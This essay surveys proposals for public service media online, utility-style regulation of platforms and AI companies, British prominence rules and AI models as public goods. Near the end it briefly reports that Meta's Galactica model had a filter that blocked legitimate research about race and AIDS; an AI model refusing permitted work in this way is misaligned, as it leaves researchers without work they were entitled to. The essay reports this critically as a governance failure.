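Much of Murdock's proposal depends on audiences talking back. In his thesis, *Public Broadcasters, the Internet, and Democracy* (2009), which includes his 2008 article on the subject, Hallvard Moe argues that public broadcasters should use the internet for dissemination as well as dialogue. Dissemination is the older, one-way form of communication, which sends the same message to anyone who cares to receive it. The tenants in the housing estate example need both, because a forum helps them argue about the demolition but won't reach a tenant who has never heard of the plan.

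Moe wants broadcasters to use both forms against two threats to public debate, enclosure and balkanisation. A forum that admits only subscribers would be an example of enclosure. Balkanisation splits the public into groups that never encounter each other, and separate forums for tenants and homeowners could contribute to it.

Moe compared the internet services of the BBC, Norway's NRK and Germany's ARD and ZDF since the mid-1990s, and found that governments had mostly regulated them ad hoc. He was more critical of the European Union, whose policy followed the logic of competition law. Competition regulators reasonably ask whether a publicly funded website takes business from private ones, but Moe argues that the EU's approach could not account for what such a website contributes to democracy. He explored the limits of what public money should support by looking at activities on the margins,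 including discussion forums, games and the virtual world Second Life.

In a 2013 article, Mark Andrejevic extended the argument from websites to platforms. Broadcasting began when content was scarce, and a public broadcaster could help by making more of it. Online there is a glut of content, and another good documentary does little for a citizen who never finds it, so the services that sort information matter as much as those that produce it. Andrejevic therefore wanted public service media to include search and social networking. In a passage that Murdock quotes, he called for a public search engine meant to create "a more informed citizenry" instead of attracting clicks on advertisements.

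Andrejevic considered regulating Google and Facebook as public utilities but thought building alternatives made more sense. He made exceptions for rules that help users move between services and rules that require platforms and networks to be neutral. A neutrality rule can stop a search engine from favouring its owner's shop, but the owner still decides what the engine is for. *Social Media and the Public Sphere*, an article in the journal tripleC, makes the related criticism that research on online debate often overlooks platform ownership.

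A public owner would still have to decide what makes a citizen better informed. If a tenant searches for the name of her housing estate, a public search engine could put the council's notice first, or the residents' campaign, or a newspaper's investigation of the developer. Each would inform her about something different. The goal of informing citizens rules out ranking pages by advertising revenue, but someone would have to choose among the other possible rankings and justify the choice.

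### Universality and shared experience

Public service broadcasters already have principles for making such choices. *Principles of Public Service for the 21st Century*, a chapter in a 2018 collection on public service television, names four that underlie earlier thinking: independence, universality, citizenship and quality. It argues that these principles have broadened in the digital era.

Georgina Born distinguishes three senses of universality. The first is access, meaning that everyone can receive the service. *Universality* (Martin, 2023) divides access into reaching every place, whatever the infrastructure costs, and being free at the point of use, with users sharing the cost fairly. The second is universality of genre, a full range of programmes from news to comedy. The third is social and cultural universality, meaning that the service addresses the whole population and reflects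 the groups that make it up.

Moving a service online makes all three harder to achieve. Viewers now need a broadband connection and a suitable device. Murdock reports that just over half of Britons aged over 75 had no access to a computer at home in 2020, and he suggests using taxes to pay for basic connections. The early BBC could put a Dickens serial directly after a variety show and hope the audience would stay. An online service that learns that a viewer likes comedy may show her nothing else, even if its catalogue contains every genre. Similarly, programmes by and about a minority may be easy for its members to find while nobody else sees them.

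Some critics want the BBC to narrow its range and object when it competes with commercial channels for large audiences. Peter Goddard replies in *Debating 'Distinctiveness'*, from the same 2018 collection, that a universal service has to include people who want popular programmes. He contrasts the BBC with PBS, the American public television network, which people often see as an unpopular alternative to the main channels. Broadcasters also can't know in advance which programmes will be popular. *The Great British Bake Off*, for example, began as a minority-interest series with modest ratings.

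Universality can also give a broadcaster competing aims, because it involves serving both what people share and what makes them different. The British Academy's *Rethinking the Principles of Public Service Media for the Digital Society*, which summarises a discussion of this problem that Born co-chaired in December 2022, gives the BBC as an example. The BBC brings the nation together on occasions such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, and it also runs the Asian Network and local services for particular communities. Participants favoured an approach they called "difference in unity". The summary also draws on earlier work by Born to suggest that broadcasters can arrange encounters between communities.

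Suppose a city has a large Somali population. A Somali-language channel would serve that group but might never reach other residents. A drama about a Somali family, shown to everyone at peak time, could give the group recognition and the city a shared experience. It would also take a slot that some viewers would rather give to another programme. The British Academy accepts that public service media must provide what audiences need as well as what they want, and says this need is challenging to define. The argument from citizenship therefore has the same difficulty as the argument from merit goods, because someone has to decide on other people's behalf what they need.

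Peter Goodwin doubts that universality was ever as ambitious as its defenders suggest. In the chapter *Universal – But Not Necessarily Useful* (abstract on The Communication Initiative's website), he argues that it always consisted of two narrow principles, geographical coverage and broad appeal. Both were vague from the beginning and had many exceptions. Editors can apply a vague principle by judging each programme, but software engineers need a more exact one, and Born has since helped to develop the commonality metric for that purpose.

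### Three proposals for new institutions

In *The Case for Digital Public Infrastructure* (2020), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Ethan Zuckerman proposes many small public-minded services. Fuchs and Unterberger instead give the main role to public broadcasters in their manifesto. Jay mostly asks why earlier efforts failed and does not propose a specific design.

| | Who would pay | Who would run it | Who would oversee it |
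|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman | Companies that sell advertising based on tracking, through a levy of about 1%, with early support from governments and foundations | Many separate groups, including non-profits and public broadcasters | Each community for its own rules; researchers, regulators or the public for the algorithms |
| Fuchs and Unterberger | The public, through a digital licence fee or a tax, with some funding across borders | Public broadcasters in an international network, with universities, museums and civic groups | Bodies independent of government and business, with public hearings and outside evaluation |
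| Jay | Undecided | Undecided, and not necessarily a single institution | Undecided, though policy makers would set public goals |

Zuckerman concludes from the history of American broadcasting that a country can add a public service long after companies have taken over a medium. By the 1930s commercial networks dominated US radio, and non-profit stations had less than 2% of the market. In 1967 Congress nevertheless created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which led to PBS and National Public Radio.

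Zuckerman's levy would apply to advertising that tracks users or builds profiles of them. Google, Facebook and Alibaba together earned about $200 billion from digital advertising, so a 1% levy on that revenue would raise about $2 billion a year. He estimates $1–2 billion, because companies might track people less to avoid the charge. Even $1 billion is more than twelve times the $80 million annual budget of the foundation behind Wikipedia. But the fund would depend on the practice it was meant to replace, so the levy would raise less if one of the fund's projects drew advertisers away from tracking.

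He would spend the money mainly on tools and research. Newspapers worldwide took in over $10 billion less in 2017 than in 2013, far more than the levy could replace, and he expected many Americans to distrust publicly funded news. The tools might include specialised search engines and an advertising network that chooses advertisements based on the content of the web page instead of tracking the reader. He also wanted many small social networks with their own rules. The Bahraini activist Esra'a al Shafei created one such network for gay and transgender Arab teenagers. It bans profile photographs because the authorities might use them to identify people. New members must log in to read a certain number of times before they can comment, and post several supportive comments before they can start a conversation.

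A network like this needs members who are willing to govern it, and Zuckerman thinks the experience would teach them skills that a democracy needs. He does not say who would divide the levy among the groups. Whoever did would have a lot of power, since a small network might close if it lost its grant.

The manifesto in Fuchs and Unterberger's book calls for public broadcasters to run platforms that carry no advertising, store as little personal data as possible and publish the code of their algorithms. It argues that opening channels on YouTube or Facebook is not enough, because this makes those companies more important and leaves their business model unchanged. A later chapter suggests that the licence fee should rise with income and that people who pay it should direct a small part of it to programmes they choose.

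The editors developed these ideas through a survey with 141 responses and an online debate to which they invited 82 scholars and media professionals. The survey was not meant to represent the public, and the manifesto mostly reflects the views of people who already supported public service media. Unterberger works for the Austrian public broadcaster ORF, which would presumably help run the new platforms.

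Murdock agrees that broadcasters should lead. When Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of Britain's Labour Party, suggested a separate British Digital Corporation in 2018, Murdock thought a new body would face the same political and economic pressures that had weakened public funding for culture. He thought the BBC at least had an audience and a reputation, but accepted that it needed more democratic governance and better protection from politicians.

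Justin Schlosberg, a journalism scholar, thinks a large central broadcaster is easier to pressure, because orders can pass from governors to managers to editors. In *The BBC: A Radical Rethink*, he points to Poland, where a 2016 law gave the government control over appointing and dismissing public broadcasting chiefs. He would reorganise the BBC as a network, following the Dutch system. At the time, ten associations shared most of the airtime there. Eight were cooperatives with members from different parts of society, and the central organisation did not have overall editorial control. This arrangement would also suit a public social network, because a minister who wanted to bury a story would have to persuade several independent editors.

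The two camps also disagree about the BBC's conduct during the general strike of 1926. Zuckerman says the BBC established its independence by giving a voice to both the government and labour leaders, while Schlosberg calls its reporting compromised. The manifesto promises a "radical governance structure" free of outside influence, but it gives no rules for appointing and dismissing the people in charge, so it is hard to know whether this structure would protect a platform better than the BBC's arrangements did in 1926.

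### Why the mission stayed in broadcasting

Jay, a former head of policy at the British public service broadcaster Channel 4, attributes much of this to commercial opposition. In the 1990s the BBC's director-general, John Birt, took the corporation online. Commercial rivals complained that a publicly funded broadcaster was overreaching and campaigned successfully to restrain it. The BBC and its regulators have weighed its digital plans against possible harm to competitors ever since.

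In 2007 Ofcom's chief executive, Ed Richards, called for a Public Service Publisher, a new publicly funded organisation that would work mainly in digital media. Existing companies argued that the country did not need another institution. After three years of debate Ofcom dropped the idea, saying it had "served its purpose". Jay doubts that it would have changed much, because it was still a plan for distributing programmes and did not cover search or social networking.

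She thinks supporters of public service are partly to blame. They had to fight so hard to preserve existing broadcasters that they rarely asked what else the idea could be used for. British internet policy has meanwhile focused on protecting individuals from harm. A government paper in 2017 proposed promoting "digital citizenship", but ministers had lost interest by the time the Online Safety Act passed.

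Jay does not propose a specific model, partly because countries have organised public broadcasting in many different ways. Germany has a network of regional broadcasters. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland have replaced their licence fees with taxes, while Britain's Channel 4 has public duties but earns its money commercially. Public funding ranges from about £2 a head in the United States to about £100 in Norway. This variety supports her claim that "public service" need not mean another BBC, but a government that wanted a "public service internet" would still have to choose among these arrangements.

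### Getting people to use a public platform

A public social network could have excellent rules and still fail because people's friends are elsewhere. Suppose a student gets £1 of benefit a month from each friend she can reach on a network, and values privacy at another £10 a month. Forty of her friends use a commercial network, and five of them have also joined a public one that does not track its users. The commercial network is worth £40 a month to her and the public one £15, so she stays where she is. If all her friends moved with her, the public network would be worth £50. To attract her without them, it would have to offer privacy and other features worth more than £35.

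She could use both networks, as many people do. But she can already reach those five friends, so a second account gives her little for the trouble of checking it. Zuckerman expects most people to try an experimental network once or twice and then forget it.

His main answer is interoperability, which lets different services work together. He would require large companies to open their systems so that an independent app could show messages from several networks in one place. The student could then follow a small public network without remembering to visit it. A stronger rule could require the commercial network to exchange messages with the public one. She could then reach all forty friends from the public network, which would be worth £50 to her even if none of them switched to it.

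Data portability, the right to take your data elsewhere, would help the student less. US Senator Mark Warner proposed a law that would make it easier for people to export their data and relationships from large platforms, and Zuckerman compares this with the rule that lets people keep a phone number when they change companies. But unlike a transferred phone number, a downloaded copy of her posts does not let the student reach friends who stayed on the old network. The manifesto promises such downloads from its own platforms but says little about connecting with commercial ones. Even Andrejevic, who preferred building public platforms to regulation, wanted rules to help users move.

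Small networks can sometimes avoid the problem. Zuckerman lives in a town of 3,000 people that settles its budget at an annual meeting, and he imagines a social network that would operate for three days before the meeting and one day after. Such a network needs only the townspeople, who already have a reason to join. It would not affect Facebook's position, but Zuckerman says he does not aim to eliminate the big platforms.

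Broadcasters could instead bring an audience with them, as the BBC did with its message board on genetically modified crops. This advantage is weakest among young people. The final chapter of Fuchs and Unterberger's book acknowledges that public broadcasters are struggling to keep younger audiences, who spend more of their time on services such as TikTok and YouTube. It discusses whether a broadcaster should put its podcasts on Spotify to reach more listeners or build its own platform, but does not choose between them. People have less reason to visit a public platform if its podcasts are also on Spotify, but many may never hear the podcasts otherwise.

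A public search engine would attract users more easily than a public social network, because a person can use it whether or not her friends do. The main obstacle is the cost of building it. French and German programmers began building Quaero, a European rival to Google for images, video and cultural works, but never finished it. Zuckerman therefore suggests starting with a narrow field. Wikipedia has a similar advantage, since its articles are just as useful to a reader whose friends don't use the site. When Zuckerman wrote, it was the only non-commercial site among the world's hundred most popular, and its parent foundation had found the model difficult to repeat. The foundation's news site struggled because volunteers often reported breaking news on Wikipedia first.

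Some public institutions have started with tools for sites that people already visit. By 2020 the largest Dutch public broadcasters had joined festivals and arts organisations in a coalition called Public Spaces. Its members wanted to host discussions of their programmes and events with open-source software, instead of a commercial comment service that tracks users. Viewers could then discuss a programme on the broadcaster's own site without having to persuade their friends to move to a new platform. The coalition was also developing a badge for software that met its standards on openness and privacy.

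In February 2023 public broadcasters from Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland announced a similar effort with the American organisation New_Public. Their Public Spaces Incubator was to develop formats and tools for online conversations without abuse. Jay also lists the BBC's experiments with Mastodon, a network of connected servers, and British community groups that build software for their own needs. Zuckerman has founded an institute to develop and study social networks with civic goals. In December 2023 Jay found these efforts promising but scattered. Most had begun on their organisers' own initiative, and no government policy gave them the money or scale to compete with the large platforms.

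## The case for public duties on private platforms and AI companies

Most people will probably keep using YouTube, Google and Instagram even if public broadcasters build alternatives. Another group of writers would therefore leave these platforms in private hands and attach public duties to them, an approach that Andrejevic thought second best. These writers draw on the rules for railways, telephone networks and electricity suppliers. American law has long let investors own such businesses on condition that the businesses deal fairly with everyone who depends on them.

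### What makes a business a utility

The category of public utility has never been precisely defined. Besides railways, banks and the telegraph, utility law has at times covered blacksmiths, grain elevators and slaughterhouses. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, explains in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026) that the test was always family resemblance rather than a checklist, though he finds some common features.

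A utility is usually an input to many other activities, as electricity is to baking, printing and surgery. Customers usually cannot trade the service among themselves, which gives the supplier power over them. Competition also fails to protect them, sometimes because one company can serve everyone more cheaply than two. If a town's water pipes cost £10 million a year to maintain and the water costs £1 per household, a single company serving 100,000 households has an average cost of £101 per household. Two companies with their own pipes and half the households each would have average costs of £201. Network effects and the difficulty of switching supplier can also weaken competition.

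Sitaraman stresses that utility law often protects businesses as well as consumers. For example, a farmer who paid more than his neighbour to ship the same grain could not compete, however well he farmed. The law's wider aims included extending a network across a whole country and limiting the political power of the very rich.

### The main tools

Suppose a company rents out computing power and also sells a legal chatbot. A start-up pays it £6 million a year for computing power to run a rival chatbot, which earns £8 million. The company could put the start-up out of business by refusing to serve it. A duty to serve prevents this. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) traces this duty to English courts, which have applied a similar one to inns since at least the fourteenth century.

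The company could instead charge the start-up £9 million and its own chatbot division £6 million. A non-discrimination rule requires the same price and quality of service for customers in similar positions, and regulators have traditionally made utilities publish their prices so that anyone can check. But the company could comply by charging both £9 million. The start-up would close, while the company's own division would show a loss only on paper, because the money would stay within the company.

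For this reason some regulators also set prices. In a common American method, they work out how much a utility may collect from all its customers in a year:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted rate of return × capital invested)

If the computing service costs £40 million a year to run and investors have put £200 million into it, a permitted return of 8% allows it to collect £56 million a year. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that a company under this rule may build more than it needs. Whenever the permitted return is higher than the cost of raising money, each extra pound of capital adds to profit, so the rule could encourage expensive overbuilding of data centres.

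Separation bans the company from owning a chatbot, which removes its motive for mistreating the start-up. In 1906 the Hepburn Act stopped American railways from carrying most goods made by companies in which they held a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, consider separation easier to enforce than non-discrimination. A regulator only has to see which businesses a company is in, whereas enforcing equal treatment requires it to monitor prices and service or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to make them. But a separated company can still overcharge customers or turn them away, so it may need the other rules as well.

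The last tool is interconnection, a form of the interoperability that Zuckerman wants for social networks. American telephone companies had to connect each other's calls. A standard interface for computing services would similarly let the start-up switch suppliers without rewriting its software.

American competition law achieves little of this by itself. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint from internet providers that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply to the public. The Court reasoned that AT&T had no duty to deal with them at all. In a 2004 case, it had warned that companies may invest less in facilities that they have to share. This is a good reason for caution while AI companies are still deciding how much to build. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that waiting is also risky, because an industry gains the political power to block regulation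 as it grows. They reject policy analyst Adam Thierer's advice to let companies innovate first and deal with harms later.

### Which rules suit which parts of AI

An AI product depends on several layers of supply, from chips to the application people use. Sitaraman thinks anyone who wants to regulate AI as a utility has to decide which layers need regulation and which tools suit each one. His 2024 article with Tejas Narechania, another law professor, makes the following suggestions.

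| Layer | Suggested rules |
|---|---|
| Chips | Equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
| Cloud computing, the rental of processing power in data centres | Separation from models and applications; equal access at published prices; easier switching between suppliers |
| Data | Equal access to commercially available collections |
| Models | Equal access for application developers; a common interface; possibly shared training, so that all developers benefit from what each one's users teach the model |

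The argument is strongest for cloud computing, which nearly every AI developer needs. *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. The first three also sell their own models and applications, so they have the same conflict of interest as the company in the example. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) likewise proposes separation, neutrality and rules that make data easy to move. Freely downloadable models do not end this dependence, because most people who download a large model still have to rent machines to run it.

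Models are a harder case because the leaders keep changing. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI's share had fallen from half at the end of 2023, a much faster loss of customers than a water company would normally see. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a "serial monopoly", in which companies take turns at dominance for a few months each, could harm application developers more than an ordinary one, but they offer little evidence for this. The turnover does make price regulation look unsuitable, since customers might move to a new model while a regulator was still calculating a fair price for the old one. It is a weaker argument against protecting developers from being cut off by their supplier.

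Windsurf, which makes software that writes code using other companies' models, was in that position in 2025. On 5 May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some of its Claude models. Anthropic, which sold a competing coding product, said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan added that it would be odd "to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some Windsurf users left for competitors, and OpenAI's purchase never went through.

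Ramzanali and Rajan propose a rule that would have forbidden the cut-off. Model companies could still charge more for faster service but could not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in access, speed, price or quality. Much would depend on how a court interpreted "similarly situated". Anthropic could argue that a customer its main rival is about to buy is not in the same situation as an independent one.

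The proposal also makes exceptions for unlawful activity, fraud and security risks. Some exceptions are necessary, because without them a model company would have to serve people it reasonably thought were dangerous. But a company could also use them as a pretext for refusing a competitor, and a regulator would need a lot of technical knowledge to tell which refusals were legitimate.

These rules mainly protect businesses that build on models. For ordinary users, Chen (2026) suggests in *Access to Generative AI* that access to a technology becomes a right rather than a privilege once people cannot take a meaningful part in society without it. If generative AI reaches that point, a duty to serve would have to cover people who cannot afford the market price, and somebody would have to pay for their access.

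### Utilities for democracy

Simons and Ghosh call Facebook and Google "utilities for democracy", and base their case on the companies' power to decide which news people see rather than on prices. A price cap would not affect that power, and it would not help users either, because Facebook and Google's search engine are already free.

Simons and Ghosh revive an idea from *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1877 case in which the Supreme Court let Illinois limit what warehouses charged to store grain. The Court reasoned that the warehouses were "affected with a public interest". Simons and Ghosh say the same of ranking algorithms, but take no firm position on whether Facebook and Google are natural monopolies. Facebook's feed combines the predictions of hundreds of models, each estimating something specific, such as the chance that a user will share a post. Small changes in order can matter a great deal.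 In one study they cite, the first search result received 33% of the traffic and the second 18%. Simons and Ghosh object to one company alone controlling these rankings, even if it ranks things well, because citizens have no say in them.

The older idea of a utility was very broad. In 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark counted radio, flood prevention, the Federal Reserve and public health as utilities. A definition this broad can justify regulating Facebook, but it gives regulators little guidance on what to require of it. Simons and Ghosh therefore propose four kinds of obligation.

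Companies would have to respect public values such as equal access, safety and privacy. They would have to explain to citizens how their rankings work, and give regulators more technical information, including the data they use to train their models. They would also have to build firewalls between advertising and decisions about public debate, as newspapers separate their advertising and editorial staff. Finally, they would have to involve the public in decisions. Citizen juries, for example, could consider how a platform should handle political advertising, and monthly meetings could bring citizens together with executives and officials. (Simons was a visiting researcher at Facebook when he co-wrote the paper, as it discloses.)

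The firewall between engineers and the advertising business would probably do less than its supporters hope. Facebook earned more than 98% of its revenue from advertising, so engineers who keep people scrolling help that business even if they never meet anyone who works in it. A citizen jury could challenge the goal of keeping people scrolling, but only if the company had to act on the jury's decisions.

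### What non-discrimination could mean for a feed

Simons and Ghosh admit that a railway is easier to govern than a feed. People broadly agree that a railway should carry passengers and goods efficiently and fairly, but they disagree about what a feed should promote. A railway can also add wagons when demand rises, but only one item can be at the top of a screen.

The easiest rule to apply would ban a platform from favouring items because it owns them. In 2021 the European Union's General Court found that Google had favoured its own shopping comparison service over competing ones. A regulator could test for this by checking whether two items that differ only in their owner get the same rank. A platform might still favour its own videos indirectly, for instance by rewarding a format that only it uses. The test also doesn't help decide whether a council's demolition notice should rank above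 a football video, because the two differ in almost every way.

A second kind of rule would require a platform to publish its ranking criteria and apply them to everyone, which would prevent an executive from quietly demoting a critic. However, a platform could follow this rule and still rank everything by predicted clicks, which would always place the football video above the demolition notice.

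Non-discrimination can also protect the people who see the items. Suppose an employer pays a platform to show an advertisement for a well-paid job 1,000 times, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women are qualified for it. The platform predicts that 3% of the men and 2% of the women would click. To get the most clicks, it shows the advertisement only to men and expects 30 clicks. If it showed the advertisement to 500 men and 500 women, it would expect 25, only five fewer. A difference of one percentage point in predicted click rates has kept every woman from seeing the job. Simons and Ghosh would require platforms to correct this kind of pattern. They quote Senator Mark Warner, who thought some inefficiency was acceptable for the sake of fairness in jobs, credit and housing.

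This rule works for jobs because most people agree that men and women should hear about the same vacancies, but people disagree about how much coverage each political party deserves. The position paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that complete neutrality in AI systems is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it. Even a feed that shows the newest posts first favours whoever posts most often. Non-discrimination rules can therefore remove some bad reasons for ranking one item above another, but platforms still need good reasons for the rankings they choose.

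### Prominence rules in Britain

A prominence rule legally requires a platform or device maker to make public service content easy to find, which means favouring some items because of who made them. This is the most direct way the law applies the public service argument to recommendation, and it is in tension with neutrality.

In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 led to rules that gave the BBC and other public service channels prominent positions in on-screen television guides. The Media Act 2024 extends the principle to smart televisions and streaming devices. The main platforms on these devices must carry the public service broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX, and display them prominently. The Act does not control what YouTube recommends, so the rules do not apply to what a viewer sees after opening YouTube on a smart television.

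In a July 2025 review of public service media, Ofcom recommended that public service broadcasters' programmes should be easy to find on YouTube, on commercial terms that are fair to the broadcasters. It thought this especially important for news and children's programmes, and saw a strong case for legislation.

The government took up the idea in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Watch this Space*. *UK plans trusted news source prominence* (Mann, 2026) reports that the paper set out options for requiring social media and video-sharing platforms to make news from public service media and "other trustworthy providers" easy to find. The plan concentrates on news, but it covers more platforms than YouTube and could benefit newspapers as well as broadcasters. The media minister, Ian Murray, hoped companies would cooperate but said the government could legislate. Ministers were also considering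 special rules for times of unrest or crisis, according to *UK plans to give established media more visibility on YouTube and TikTok* (Savage, 2026).

Viewing habits explain much of the urgency. The BBC and YouTube each had 19% of video viewing in the third quarter of 2025, according to government figures in *Defend public service broadcasters* (2026), an article in The Freelance, a newsletter from a branch of the National Union of Journalists. The consultation also proposed ending over-the-air television broadcasts in 2034, after which everyone would watch online. The Freelance argued that YouTube's algorithm would then control what news and culture people saw. It supported prominence even though some freelance journalists compete with the BBC on YouTube.

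### Prominence in a personalised feed

A television guide shows everyone the same list, so a regulator can easily check whether BBC One is near the top. YouTube gives each user a different home page. Suppose it ranks videos by the chance that the user will watch them, and a new law requires it to double the score of public service news. One viewer has a 30% chance of watching her favourite cooking channel and a 20% chance of watching a BBC bulletin. The bulletin's score rises to 40% and it moves to the top. Another viewer has only a 5% chance of watching the bulletin, so its doubled score of 10% leaves it well below his football videos.

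Doubling the score therefore mostly helps people who already watch some news. A reserved place on every home page would put the bulletin in front of both viewers, which is closer to what universality requires, but the football fan may well scroll past it. A regulator that only counted how often YouTube showed the bulletin could find the two designs equally successful, so it would also need to know who saw the bulletin and whether they watched it.

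YouTube objected that it might have to recommend certain news channels ahead of other creators' videos. *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* (Sood, 2026) reports the company's warning that creators could reach fewer people and that recommendations could feel less personal, and says that it also emailed creators about the plan. The objection is valid, because a prominence rule has no effect unless it shows some people videos that the software would not have chosen, but the size of the effect depends on the rule's details. Reserving one in twenty places on a home page would take at most 5% of them from other videos, and a rule limited to elections and emergencies would do so on only a few days a year. YouTube already promotes news from sources it considers authoritative during major events, so part of the disagreement is about who chooses the sources.

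That choice would be difficult for the government too. Savage expects news outlets, broadcasters and creators to fight over who counts as a trustworthy provider. A list of approved organisations is simple to administer, but a careful reporter who works alone on YouTube could lose her place to a careless newspaper. A broadcaster that relied on the list might also hesitate to offend the ministers who could change it.

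Germany's Media State Treaty, which took effect in November 2020, requires television interfaces to give prominence to public broadcasters and to private services that regulators select for their public value. For search engines and social networks, it has a non-discrimination rule instead. Large services must publish the main criteria by which they select and order content, and may not, without good reason, systematically depart from those criteria to help or harm particular journalism. This protects small news sites as well as public broadcasters, but it does not help good journalism that ranks badly under criteria such as predicted clicks.

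The two principles came into conflict in Germany when Google began to display information from the health ministry in special boxes on its results pages. NetDoktor, a commercial health site, sued, and in February 2021 a Munich court provisionally stopped the arrangement under competition law. The ministry's information may have been reliable, but the boxes drew attention away from other publishers of health information. A British prominence law would have to authorise this kind of favouritism explicitly.

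Britain's consultation closed on 31 August 2026. In late September the government was still considering whether to force platforms to carry public service media, according to *Platforms Will Push Back* (Taylor, 2026). Even a quick decision might take years to change anyone's feed. In October, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the regulator had added 450 people to take on its online safety duties and had spent a year and a half writing codes of practice, which had to exist before it could begin enforcement (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

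## AI models as public goods

Utility rules would make AI companies treat their customers fairly, but the companies would still own their models and decide what to build next. Other writers want governments to fund models that everyone can use, or developers to publish what they make. They often say that AI is, or should be, a public good. Only some parts of an AI system are public goods in the economic sense, and each part needs a different policy.

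### Which parts people can share

| Part of the system | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner shut people out? | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No | Hardly | Pay for the training, since few people will pay for a copy |
| Weights that a company keeps private | No | Yes | Regulate access or pay for publication |
| Training data | No | Yes, through secrecy or copyright | Pay for collections that companies have little reason to make |
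| Safety findings | No | Only until someone publishes them | Fund the research and require publication |
| Computing time | Yes | Yes | Decide who gets it and at what price |
| Access to a running model | Yes, because each answer uses computing time | Yes | Subsidise access or require fair treatment |

Published model weights come closest to a textbook public good. One user's download leaves no less for others, and the developer cannot take back the downloaded file. A licence can still legally exclude some users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires very large platforms to ask for separate permission.

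Safety findings are hard to fund because they are easy to share. Suppose a test that reveals when a model is deceiving its users would cost £2 million to develop and be worth £1 million to each of five AI companies. The test is worth £5 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone. The five could split the cost at £400,000 each, but each would rather let the other four pay.

Markets also neglect some training data. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026) quotes a policymaker who worries about Pacific island languages with only a few thousand speakers and says that knowledge of such languages has "basically no market value". A government or development bank could pay for recordings and texts that every developer could then use.

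Computing time is an ordinary private good, which limits how far a public chatbot can resemble a public broadcast. If each answer uses 0.2p of computing time and a million people ask ten questions a day, the service costs £7.3 million a year to run. With ten million people, it costs £73 million. A radio broadcast costs the same however many people listen, which is why Samuelson objected to charging listeners. His objection does not apply to a chatbot, because each extra question adds to the cost. A small charge or a daily limit could therefore be sensible, even if the model's weights are free to download.

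### Public AI as an alternative to regulation

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, suggest several forms of public AI: a public chatbot that competes with private ones, a national agency similar to a health service, or library-like organisations that help people use a variety of models. Whether AI is public depends on who funds and governs it, since a company and a public agency could run the same weights. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) similarly calls for affordable access to the capabilities people need to take part in public life, and for public control over development.

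Vincent and colleagues think public AI would improve regulation as well as offer an alternative to it. An official who has had to remove personal information from a training set can better judge a company's claim that doing so is impossible. Governments also have experience bringing contractors together on large projects, such as the Human Genome Project. Drafting regulations is mostly work for specialists, but anyone can try a public chatbot and complain about it. The government could use hearings or votes to decide how the chatbot should work.

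The case for public AI is stronger as a complement to regulation than as an alternative. A public model protects only the people who use it, so a government would still need rules for private models that help criminals or mislead their users. The government would also be regulating its own competitors. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the public body could also be liable for harmful answers, and that its service has to be good enough to compete with private ones or "risk irrelevance".

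### What developers owe the commons

Another argument is that many people contributed to the data used to train AI models, but the companies that build the models may keep most of the profit. Huang and Siddarth (2023) point out in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that developers trained their models on Wikipedia, books, public code and billions of Reddit comments. Developers also relied on non-profits such as Common Crawl, which collects and stores copies of web pages. OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to select pages for one of its training sets.

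Huang and Siddarth also think the models could damage the commons. People who get answers from a chatbot instead of Wikipedia are less likely to become editors. Models can also produce text with subtle errors faster than volunteers can correct it. Huang and Siddarth call the digital commons a common-pool resource. The term fits the volunteers' time better than the articles they write, because an editor who spends an evening removing machine-written errors cannot spend it writing a new article.

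Koren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about open-source software in a 2026 economic model, which Stinckwich and colleagues describe. Coding agents choose and combine packages without the user dealing with the packages' maintainers. Many maintainers earn money through contact with users. If they have no other income, fewer people will write packages, and society can be worse off even though programming is faster.

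What the companies owe in return is less clear. Many contributors chose licences that let anyone reuse their work, and many also benefit from chatbots. Individual payments would also be tiny. If a company with revenue of £1 billion shared 1% of it among 10 million contributors, each would get £1. Huang and Siddarth mostly propose collective remedies instead, such as companies disclosing what they trained on, contributing high-quality data to the commons and jointly funding organisations that audit models. These remedies make sense even if contributors have no right to payment, because developers need the commons too, but no single company has enough reason to maintain it alone.

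### Democratic control

The Forum on Information and Democracy's 2024 report, *AI as a Public Good: Ensuring Democratic Control of AI in the Information Space*, uses "public good" in the civic sense. The Forum is concerned that AI systems increasingly influence what citizens read and believe, while the companies behind them decide how those systems work. Its recommendations include a certification scheme for AI companies modelled on fair trade labels and a right for users to choose recommender systems that do not maximise engagement, neither of which requires a government to own a model.

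Huang and Siddarth describe a case in which this kind of control might have helped. Galactica, Meta's model for scientists, had a filter that blocked legitimate research about race and AIDS. A small team usually makes such decisions with little outside advice, and publishing the weights afterwards does not give anyone else a say in them. Patients or researchers might have noticed the problem with Galactica's filter sooner.

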